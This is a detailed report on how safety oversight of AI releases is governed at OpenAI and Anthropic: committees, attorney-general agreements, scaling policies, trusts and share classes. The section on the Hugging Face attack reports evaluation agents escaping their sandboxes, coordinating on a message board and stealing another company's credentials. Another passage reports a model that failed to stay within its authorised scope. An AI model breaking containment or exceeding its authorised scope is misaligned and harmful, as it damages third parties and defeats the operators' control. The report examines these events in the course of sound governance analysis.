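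The SSC remained a committee of the Foundation's board, so it has only the Foundation's authority, but the PBC is a separate corporation with its own directors. To address this, paragraph 9 of the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires the Foundation and the PBC to make a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Because the Foundation owns shares in the PBC, §122(18) of Delaware's corporation law now expressly allows this kind of agreement.

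The word "effective" could mean that the PBC needs the committee's consent before every major release, or only that the committee can stop a release when it objects. Under paragraph 9, the right must match the practice before the restructuring, but OpenAI had not published the details of that practice. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays".

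Paragraph 11 is stronger because it lets the committee *require* measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. If a model scores below every danger level but the committee's members distrust the tests, they can still stop it, and management cannot cite the scores as grounds for releasing it.

Paragraph 8 limits what OpenAI's directors may consider on safety and security. The law normally requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance different interests, but on these issues OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. This rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

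A director who votes to release a doubtful model because a rival is winning customers breaks the rule. Another director could cast the same vote without breaking it if she believes the model helps defenders find software flaws before attackers do, or that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful companies. The rule does not require directors to be cautious, and a court would struggle to establish a director's real reason for a vote.

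Under the memorandum, the SSC's chair may not be a PBC director, but he can attend all PBC board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive (paragraph 10). The Foundation can remove PBC directors as well as appoint them (paragraph 2). The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of change, including a change of mission, a sale of the company and most issues of new shares that carry votes for directors (paragraph 7). It must also give the Foundation the staff, research and models that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides (paragraph 13). Within a year, the Foundation had to have a second director who did not also sit on the PBC's board (paragraph 14).

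The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same terms, including the power to halt a release that the thresholds would permit. The press release leaves out the contract, but *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal and AI-policy advocates, cites the same approval right in the full Delaware statement.

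The two states' arrangements differ more in form than in content. California's document is an agreement that neither side can end alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. In Delaware, Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured commitments from the company and then issued a statement that she did not object. She represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in this case means all of humanity. If OpenAI persuaded one attorney general to relax a commitment, it would still owe the same commitment to the other.

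### How a release reaches the committee

Two groups inside OpenAI normally handle a model under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) before the SSC considers it. The framework is OpenAI's policy on severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new one was coming.

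The framework tracks models' ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases existing dangers, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. Models at the High threshold need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical threshold also need them during development.

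The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, assesses the evidence and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, approves or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees that decision and, under the 2025 agreements, can require a different one. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes management's decision as final, but that is true only of the company's internal process.

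If OpenAI trains a coding model that finds software flaws much better than its predecessor, staff must first decide whether it needs a full assessment or counts as an update to an earlier model. OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief the committee on "major model releases", so an executive might avoid briefing the committee by classifying the launch as minor. Altman's alleged attempt in 2023 to release GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review would have bypassed oversight in a similar way.

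Suppose the launch does count as major. The SAG concludes that the model has reached the High threshold and recommends a six-week delay to improve a filter for malicious requests. Altman rejects the advice. This override is lawful because the group only advises him.

The committee can then require the six weeks, if it knows about the disagreement. Paragraph 10 entitles Kolter to the safety information that goes to the PBC's directors. If the executives tell those directors nothing about the SAG's advice, the paragraph doesn't entitle Kolter to it either. The Foundation can ask for research and staff under paragraph 13, but someone has to know there is something to ask about. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described determinations that "may be reviewed" with the SAG, under the SSC's oversight. That wording leaves open whether every determination goes to the SAG.

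An executive could also delay the release and use the model inside the company for months, for example to write software. The SSC oversees development as well as deployment, but its clearest power is to halt releases, which would not apply during those months.

OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the new framework explained how the company met new legal requirements and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". In a later critique, Not For Private Gain (2026) called the new framework watered down. It applies largely to models that outsiders can use, and it omits the SAG's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to the critique, breaching this weaker document exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law.

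### Who could undo a refusal

Assuming the contract matches the memorandum, neither Altman nor the PBC's board can lawfully overrule the SSC if it refuses a release. The six questions have less reassuring answers when asked about the Foundation's own board.

1. Which instrument grants the power? The board's consent of September 2024 gives the committee its authority, and the contract extends that authority to the PBC. The agreements with the two attorneys general oblige OpenAI to keep both in place.
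2. Is it a power to decide, to delay or only to advise? To decide, under paragraph 11. Only the contract would show whether a release can go ahead if the committee has not yet given an answer.
3. Who judges what falls within the power? No published text defines "safety and security". Executives make the first judgment, since they choose what to bring to the committee.
4. Who can reverse a decision? Probably the Foundation's full board, on whose behalf the committee acts. Altman is one of its eleven members, and nine of the eleven, including him, are also PBC directors. OpenAI must notify California before a material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not mention notice when the board reverses a single decision.
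5. Who can remove the members or rewrite the grant? The Foundation's board, although it must choose a chair who is not a PBC director. The PBC's stockholders have no vote on the committee. They can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of that board in any twelve months, as Not For Private Gain found in the certificate. If the Foundation voted a 26 percent stake against them, they would need about 90 percent of all the other shares.
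6. Who can enforce the power? The Foundation can enforce the contract, but most of the people who would decide whether it sues the PBC are PBC directors. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments or the Foundation's directors neglect their duties.

### Two requests for delay

When O'Brien asked in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. Testifying in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. On other occasions, he added, its questions before a final review had held up a release without any formal request. He said management had not pushed back.

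Kolter's testimony is much better evidence than anything known about the Deployment Safety Board, which has no public record of a refusal. He was under oath and describing events he had taken part in, but he was also vouching for his own committee at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant. Neither he nor the company appears to have disclosed which models were late, by how long or why.

Those details would change what the lack of pushback means. The committee has real influence if OpenAI gave up a month during a close race with a competitor, but the delay is far less impressive if the engineers needed another three days anyway. In either case, management seems to have agreed to wait, so Kolter's testimony cannot show what happens when Altman wants to release a model and the committee refuses to allow it.

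### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. No release was pending. The test used agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps. Each agent was supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no access to the internet or to other agents.

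According to Not For Private Gain, the first signs of trouble had come two months earlier, when agents began communicating on an improvised message board on 12 May. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

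Employees apparently decided to let the evaluation continue in June and to resume it in July. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes or consulted it before the restart. The company has said the committee is overseeing its investigation, a role that began only after the damage had occurred.

Whether the staff bypassed the committee depends on the unpublished contract. The committee's approval right covers PBC actions "relating to safety and security", and that seems to include restarting a cyberattack test after the agents had broken out of it. If so, the staff needed the committee's approval, though they may not have known it. If the contract covers only releases, they did not need it. California's attorney general should be able to tell, because paragraph 9 requires OpenAI to give him a copy of the contract.

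### Astra and the pauses

A second test of authority followed within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework did not yet include such a standard.

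OpenAI slowed model development but did not stop it, and explained its approach on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Work on Astra could continue where it met the strictest security requirements, while many other training and testing jobs remained on hold. The new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical and said it would release the model soon.

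Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised safeguards it should have specified in advance. OpenAI could reply that the framework calls for a halt only until the company specifies a standard, which it arguably did in August. But such a rule is weak if the managers who want to continue can also write the conditions for continuing. In 2024 OpenAI promised that the SSC would approve its framework for model launches. If the committee approved the August requirements, they had an independent check, but OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether the committee did.

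There were further stops in the autumn. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI described both steps as its own and did not name the SSC as the body that decided on them.

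The committee may have privately demanded some of these pauses, and management would have good reason to present a forced halt as its own choice, especially to investors. It is equally possible that the executives decided alone and briefed the committee afterwards. Management was evidently willing to stop at considerable expense when its own tests alarmed it, which is to its credit. But the SSC's power matters most when management is not alarmed, and there is still no public case of that kind.

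### What the critics want to know

Not For Private Gain published its critique in September 2026. The signatories come from two groups that had campaigned over the restructuring, and OpenAI had subpoenaed one signatory, Nathan Calvin, while defending itself against Musk. They are not neutral, but they credit OpenAI in several places, such as rating it compliant on the power to halt releases because of Kolter's testimony. OpenAI does not seem to have replied point by point, though its executives and directors have discussed several of the same issues elsewhere.

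The critics' most basic complaint is that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board's September 2024 consent. Kolter cites confidentiality, which is a reasonable ground for withholding minutes that discuss security flaws, but it is hard to see why it should cover a contract that sets out who must approve what.

The meaning of "safety and security" is also uncertain. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee deals with "the entire swath" of such issues, from bioweapons and cyberattacks to the effects of chatbots on mental health. These are kinds of harm, but the contract has to identify kinds of decision. The critics ask whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. They also cite a press report that Astra uses a technique that makes it cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. Choosing such a technique might affect safety more than a release date does,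 yet nobody outside the company knows whether the choice needs the SSC's approval.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. In court, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The critics accept that the nonprofit was never meant to do safety research itself, but think his description ignores its duty of oversight. OpenAI's implicit answer is its 2024 statement that the SSC regularly hears from the company's safety teams.

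Those teams know the models better than any outside adviser could, but their members work for the executives whose decisions the committee reviews. The shortage of staff is harder to excuse because paragraph 13 gives the Foundation's board the final decision on which resources it reasonably needs. If the SSC lacks analysts, its parent board has either not asked for them or not insisted.

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 showed how much the committee depends on employees for warnings. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory council in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. They denied leaking to the press and rejected other allegations, including one about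 access to an executive's email. This is only their account, and OpenAI may have had proper grounds for the dismissals. However, no published document gives the SSC any say when management dismisses people who might have brought it a warning.

The most familiar criticism is that the two boards overlap. The overlap gives most SSC members a close view of the business, because they also attend the PBC's meetings as directors. But they must ignore stockholders' financial interests when they discuss safety and consider those interests when the PBC's board turns to other business. OpenAI agreed to train these directors every year on their separate duties. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training.

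The critics also count six of the ten directors then on the Foundation's board as having commercial ties, including D'Angelo, an SSC member whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. The Foundation has a financial interest in speed. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more if the share value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain had warned in 2025 that this could bias the committee's decisions on releases.

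### A second independent voice

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the US government on technology. *OpenAI Report Card*, an unfavourable assessment from October, accepts that his appointment met the requirement for a second director outside the PBC's board, about six weeks before the deadline. California's paragraph 14 refers to "at least one current NFP director", which could be read as requiring an existing director to leave the PBC's board. Delaware's version requires only that two directors sit on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's, and Christiano clearly counts as one. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer.

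Christiano does not sound like a director chosen to approve everything. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published that day, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The *Report Card* treats the timing as a public-relations move after the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but his vote counts the same whatever OpenAI's motive. If the SSC's other members have not changed, it now has five, and he and Kolter need one more vote for a majority. That vote would have to come from D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman, who all sit on both boards.

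The PBC must also publish a report on progress towards the mission at least once a year. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. None seems to have appeared in the following weeks, although OpenAI could have posted one without publicity. The memorandum sets no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that a report on its first year may come shortly after the year ends. The memorandum also doesn't require the report to cover the SSC, so even a report published on time might not mention the committee's two requests for delay.

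### What a share listing would change

In June 2026 OpenAI filed paperwork for a stock-market listing, which it now expects in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control, which depends on a special class of shares with the right to appoint the PBC's directors. The Foundation's board can choose to give up those shares. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change that materially reduces the shares' rights, but it does not need his permission.

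New shares would dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake. If that stake fell from 26 to 15 percent, other stockholders could remove a PBC director with about 78 percent of their votes instead of 90. They still could not remove Kolter or Christiano, who answer only to the Foundation's board. A listing would also make it easier for stockholders to sue over how the PBC balances interests, but their case would be weak on safety matters, where the certificate forbids directors to consider stockholders' financial interests.

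The pressure on the SSC would probably still grow. Investors and employees who own shares would see the cost of a halted release in the share price within minutes, and employees' threat to leave helped defeat the board in 2023. But a listing could help outsiders judge the committee's position. American securities rules generally require a company to file its important contracts with its prospectus. If the agreement between the Foundation and the PBC is among them, investors will be able to read whether OpenAI needs the SSC's consent before each release or may go ahead unless the committee objects.

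## Anthropic: release decisions, the trust and the founders' votes

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and still run it. The company makes the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic leaves most release decisions to two executives, whereas OpenAI gave a committee of part-time directors the power to halt a release. An independent trust elects a majority of the directors who supervise these executives. The trust can therefore change who oversees the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but can rarely give him an order.

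### How Anthropic decides on a release

Anthropic sets out who decides on releases in its published policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had reached version 3.3 by the summer of 2026. It described the process again in its Form S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) dates the confidential draft to 1 June, the public version to 26 October and an amended version to 2 November.

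Before each release, a group of employees called the Frontier Red Team checks whether the new model could help people carry out cyberattacks. Based on the results, the company decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, have the final say. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. The two executives determine together whether the company's Risk Report, its written assessment of the dangers, and the resulting plans for development or release are adequate.

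On paper, a plan needs approval from both Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so Amodei should not be able to proceed if the officer refuses to call it adequate. But Sharma mentions no rule for settling a disagreement between the two and no protection for the officer's job. A chief executive can normally replace someone who reports to him. Unless the board has reserved that decision, Amodei could respond to a refusal by appointing a more agreeable officer.

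The board has authority over both executives under Delaware law, but the policy does not require it to vote on an ordinary release. Sharma's summary of the filing says the board's safety and risk committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the committee's two members at the time of the October filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Neither Sharma nor The Standard says the committee can approve or stop a release. The board could have given it that power by resolution, as OpenAI's nonprofit did for its own committee.

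The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has a mostly informational role in releases. Anthropic created it in 2023 as a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, requires Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly. It also gives them the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to the policy's version log (Anthropic, 2026).

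The trust has an approval right in one situation. Anthropic may want to proceed mainly because its systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' AI unavoidably poses. If a plan relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. These are the decisions in which competitors' behaviour is most likely to sway management.

A dispute would probably centre on the word "heavily". Suppose Anthropic wants to release a model that could help hackers, arguing that its filters block most malicious requests and that a rival already sells an equally capable product. The trust has a veto if the plan depends on the rival's product, but Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide alone if it depends on the filters. They also have the final say on the document that weighs these arguments, so they could bypass the trust by giving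 the filters more prominence in it. The trustees could challenge that at a briefing or ask outside reviewers to look at it, but there is no mention in the policy's log of a right for them to decide which argument the plan depends on.

The timing of Risk Reports adds further uncertainty. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has deployed, and the company issues separate updates about individual models between reports. The trustees might approve a report in March and find in May that the launch that worries them needs only an update.

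Version 3.1 of the policy clarifies that Anthropic may pause development whenever it sees fit, even when the policy does not require a pause. In practice, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can stop a release by finding the plan inadequate and restart it by changing their minds. The board can also order a pause, which the executives may not lift without the board's agreement. The trust can hold up a release only by withholding its approval of a Risk Report that requires it.

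### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set thresholds for how capable a model could be before it needed stronger safeguards. The May 2025 version let the company keep its existing safeguards only while a model's abilities were well short of certain danger levels. A model that passed one of those levels needed stricter protections. When Anthropic announced the first version in 2023, it acknowledged that this system implicitly required it to pause training stronger models if its safety work fell behind. A commenter quotes that passage under the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

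Version 3.0 completely rewrote the policy and introduced the Risk Reports and published roadmaps of detailed safety goals. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* (2026) adds that the policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer stop if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

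The rewrite shifted power towards the two executives. When a rule forbids a release until certain protections are in place, a security engineer can point to a missing protection, and the chief executive has to supply it or get the rule changed. If the test is instead whether the overall assessment is adequate, the engineer can only offer an opinion, which the executives may reasonably reject. The board and the trust also have a much harder time showing afterwards that anyone broke the policy.

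However, the old thresholds were less firm than they looked. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Management was already relying on its own judgment, and the main effect of the threshold was to make that judgment look like a measurement.

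Anthropic had also loosened a rule after missing it. In 2024 it voluntarily disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. Under the pre-2026 versions of the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, so the executives could not rewrite it alone.

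### Who elects the directors

Executives decide most releases, so the main check on them is the board, which can give them orders or dismiss them. Stockholders elect the board, and the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock with very different voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
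| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the votes, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
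| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that only Class A shares are for sale to the public. Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gets votes that the partner could not acquire merely by keeping the shares.

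The trust elects four of the seven directors through its single Class T share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Sharma adds that, under the certificate of incorporation, one of the four seats carries additional approval requirements, but he does not name the approver. If the approver is the founders or the rest of the board, the trust can fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

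Founder LLC holds the single Class F share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder still active in the arrangement has one vote on how to use the share, and that a majority of the founders decides. Dario Amodei therefore needs three of the other six to agree with him. A sole controlling stockholder such as Ken Moelis did not face this restraint, although one of the six is Amodei's sister, Daniela, and the founders have all worked together for years.

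The founders' voting power exceeds 50.1 percent because they also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including certain stock options, whose votes add to the Class F vote. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which draws on CNBC, the Class F share keeps its percentage regardless of the founders' financial stake or how many new shares Anthropic issues.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules, including one that would require an independent nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on that committee. The trust can still vote as it likes for its own seats, but an executive whom the board supervises helps to nominate directors.

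Investors in Anthropic's initial public offering paid $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised by going public.

### If the trust wants a halt

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in two weeks. At a briefing, the trustees learn that some of the company's scientists distrust the tests for biological-weapons misuse. The trustees want a three-month delay. Amodei hears them out and refuses, and the Responsible Scaling Officer agrees with him.

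The trustees can immediately request an external review of the Risk Report. Finding reviewers they will approve might take a week or two, and the review several more. Anthropic's summary of version 3.2 mentions no duty to hold the model back in the meantime, so Anthropic could release it before the reviewers have read the test results.

If the plan relies heavily on the argument about other companies' risks, the trustees can refuse to approve the report, and under the policy the release has to wait. This would be by far their quickest remedy. In this example the executives say they rely on their own safeguards, so the report doesn't need the trustees' approval.

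The trustees can then turn to the directors. The board can usually meet within a few days, depending on the notice the bylaws require. If the four directors elected by the trust vote for a delay, they outvote the other three, and Amodei must obey. But these four owe their duties to the company and its stockholders and have to use their own judgment, so they are free to tell the trustees that the tests look good enough. If even one of them does so and the three directors not elected by the trust support Amodei, the delay fails.

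At that point the trust can remove the directors who disagreed and elect others. Removal could be very fast, because Delaware law normally lets stockholders act in writing without a meeting, and the trust is the only holder of Class T. Finding replacements could take weeks unless the trustees keep a list of people who have already agreed to serve, because a suitable candidate has to be willing to join the board of a company worth over a trillion dollars during a fight with its founders. The seat with the extra approval requirement might take longer to fill.

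The trust would be making a mistake if it emptied the seats before electing replacements. A board normally needs a majority of its full number to hold a valid meeting, so the three remaining directors of a seven-member board could not act. Amodei would keep the authority the board had delegated to him, and nobody could take it away until the trust elected at least one new director.

Once a majority of directors is willing, the board can order the halt and dismiss Amodei if he still refuses. The trust cannot do this itself, because its share lets it vote only on the Class T directors, and the board appoints the officers, including the chief executive. NDTV Profit also concludes that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss him.

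By then users would probably have had weeks to misuse the model, although the new board could still withdraw it because Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models. Amodei could also remain a director after losing his job, because the trust has no vote on the seats it does not fill. His vote in Founder LLC might depend on whether a dismissed founder still counts as a "continuing" one.

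In November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the company could suffer a crisis like the one at OpenAI. He said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. As a statement about legal powers, this is hard to accept today, because a board majority that the founders did not elect can dismiss the chief executive for putting growth ahead of safety. The LessWrong commenter argues that directors could win in court even if they openly expected the dismissal to cost stockholders a great deal, as long as they had used a reasonable process to weigh the stockholders' interests. Delaware's protection for PBC directors supports this argument.

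The commenter nevertheless doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice, and the events at OpenAI give some support to that doubt. Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave, led by its seven founders. But the OpenAI dispute in 2023 ended when most of the directors gave in to pressure and agreed to go. If Anthropic's directors resigned under similar pressure, the trustees could elect others who took the same view, so the founders would also have to persuade the trustees or change the trust.

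### Changing the trust without its consent

In an early public description of the trust, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), John Morley and his co-authors listed three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. The third way was for a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The required supermajority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful. Morley and his co-authors called this last route a failsafe that protected stockholders against the trustees.

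*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing the thresholds. The post suggested that if using it took two-thirds of the stock, a few large investors, possibly including Amazon and Google, might easily reach that figure. It showed that Anthropic had given outsiders too little information to tell whether the trust was powerless.

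A related post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, also noted that the trust had not yet filled a departing director's seat, which suggested that the trustees were in no hurry to use their power. The post's author had worried about a clause that let groups of stockholders enforce the trust, but was relieved when someone independent of Anthropic explained that such clauses were normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. The author had not verified this explanation.

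Anthropic openly acknowledged the failsafe in 2023, in a passage that the forum post quotes: sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted to make directors accountable for balancing profit against the public benefit when their decisions would reach far beyond Anthropic. Morley and his co-authors wrote that Anthropic saw the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". The trust therefore needs some way to end if the experiment goes wrong.

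The share offering addressed the forum post in two ways. Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the proposed certificate of incorporation as public exhibits, so their terms are no longer secret. It also created Class N shares for its strategic partners. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. They cannot use any Class N shares in those stakes to vote against the trust, except where the law gives every class a vote.

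Concern has since shifted from the investors to the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the executives in the example above have a lawful way to respond if the trust replaces the board.

The cover page of the prospectus is consistent with this claim but does not prove it. Founder LLC has 50.1 percent of the general vote, enough to win any ordinary majority alone, so the founders would need the employees only where a change requires a supermajority or a separate employee vote. Anthropic also states that Class E shares will carry votes "only on certain limited matters". Amending the trust is an obvious candidate, since a company would otherwise have little apparent reason to create a class of stock for its staff with no financial value and almost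 no votes. But the cover page does not list the limited matters or give a threshold for changing the trust. The terms that settle the question are in the certificate and the trust agreement.

Delaware's default rules would make it difficult to overrule the trust. Amending the certificate starts with a board resolution, and the trust elects most of the board. Under §242(b)(2) of the corporation law, a class of shares also gets its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights, and the trust is the only holder of Class T. If founders and employees can overrule it anyway, the documents must already contain a clause that ends or alters the trust's powers once enough stockholders vote for it. The 2023 failsafe worked this way, so a similar clause would not be surprising.

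Requiring employees to agree to changes to the trust could protect it if the alternative was to let the founders change it alone, and many people join Anthropic because they care about safety. But the requirement could also endanger the trust, because employees own stock. They could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading and most of the rest within 180 days. If the trust stopped a major release, it would need their support while the price of their shares was falling. At OpenAI in 2023, employees who were about to sell shares overwhelmingly supported the chief executive.

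### The six questions, put to the trust

1. Which instrument grants the power? The certificate of incorporation gives the trust its votes for directors. Its briefings, its right to outside reviews and its approval of some Risk Reports come only from the Responsible Scaling Policy.
2. Is it a power to decide, to delay or only to advise? The trust decides who fills its seats, subject to the extra requirement for one of them. On releases it usually advises, and it decides only when the plan relies heavily on the risks that other developers pose.
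3. Who judges what falls within the power? Apparently the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, since they have the final say on the Risk Report and the plans that follow from it.
4. Who can reverse a decision? No other stockholder can fill the trust's seats in its place. The board could probably weaken the trust's role in releases by rewriting the policy, but the trust could respond by replacing the directors who voted for this.
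5. Who can remove the members or rewrite the grant? The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. On the 2023 terms a supermajority of stockholders could rewrite the trust, and on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees can do so now.
6. Who can enforce the power? The trustees, the company and Founder LLC can all enforce the trust agreement. Other investors must together hold at least 10 percent of the voting shares, leaving out the Class F share and any shares that trustees own. According to Sharma, they must have held them for a year and must keep them throughout the lawsuit.

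The 10 percent requirement rules out almost everyone. At the offer price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so even excluding the shares that do not count, a group would probably need tens of billions of dollars of stock. Anyone who first bought on the listing day could not qualify before November 2027. Stockholders need far less stock to sue a listed PBC over how its directors balance competing interests. If the founders and the trustees reached a private understanding that ignored the agreement, the company might be the only other party able to object, and those two groups elect its whole board.

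### The case for the design and the case against it

The design protects Anthropic very well against outside investors. In June 2026, before the public filing, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) relayed a criticism from Harvard Law that the stock market would have the final say on safety. Under the structure Anthropic later published, Class A shareholders cannot outvote the trust or the founders even if they all vote together, so an activist fund that wanted faster releases could not elect any directors even if it bought every share on the market.

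This protection is valuable because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within twelve months. It has warned investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that lowers the value of their shares. Under these conditions, an ordinary board that delayed a model for three months might soon face a campaign to replace its directors.

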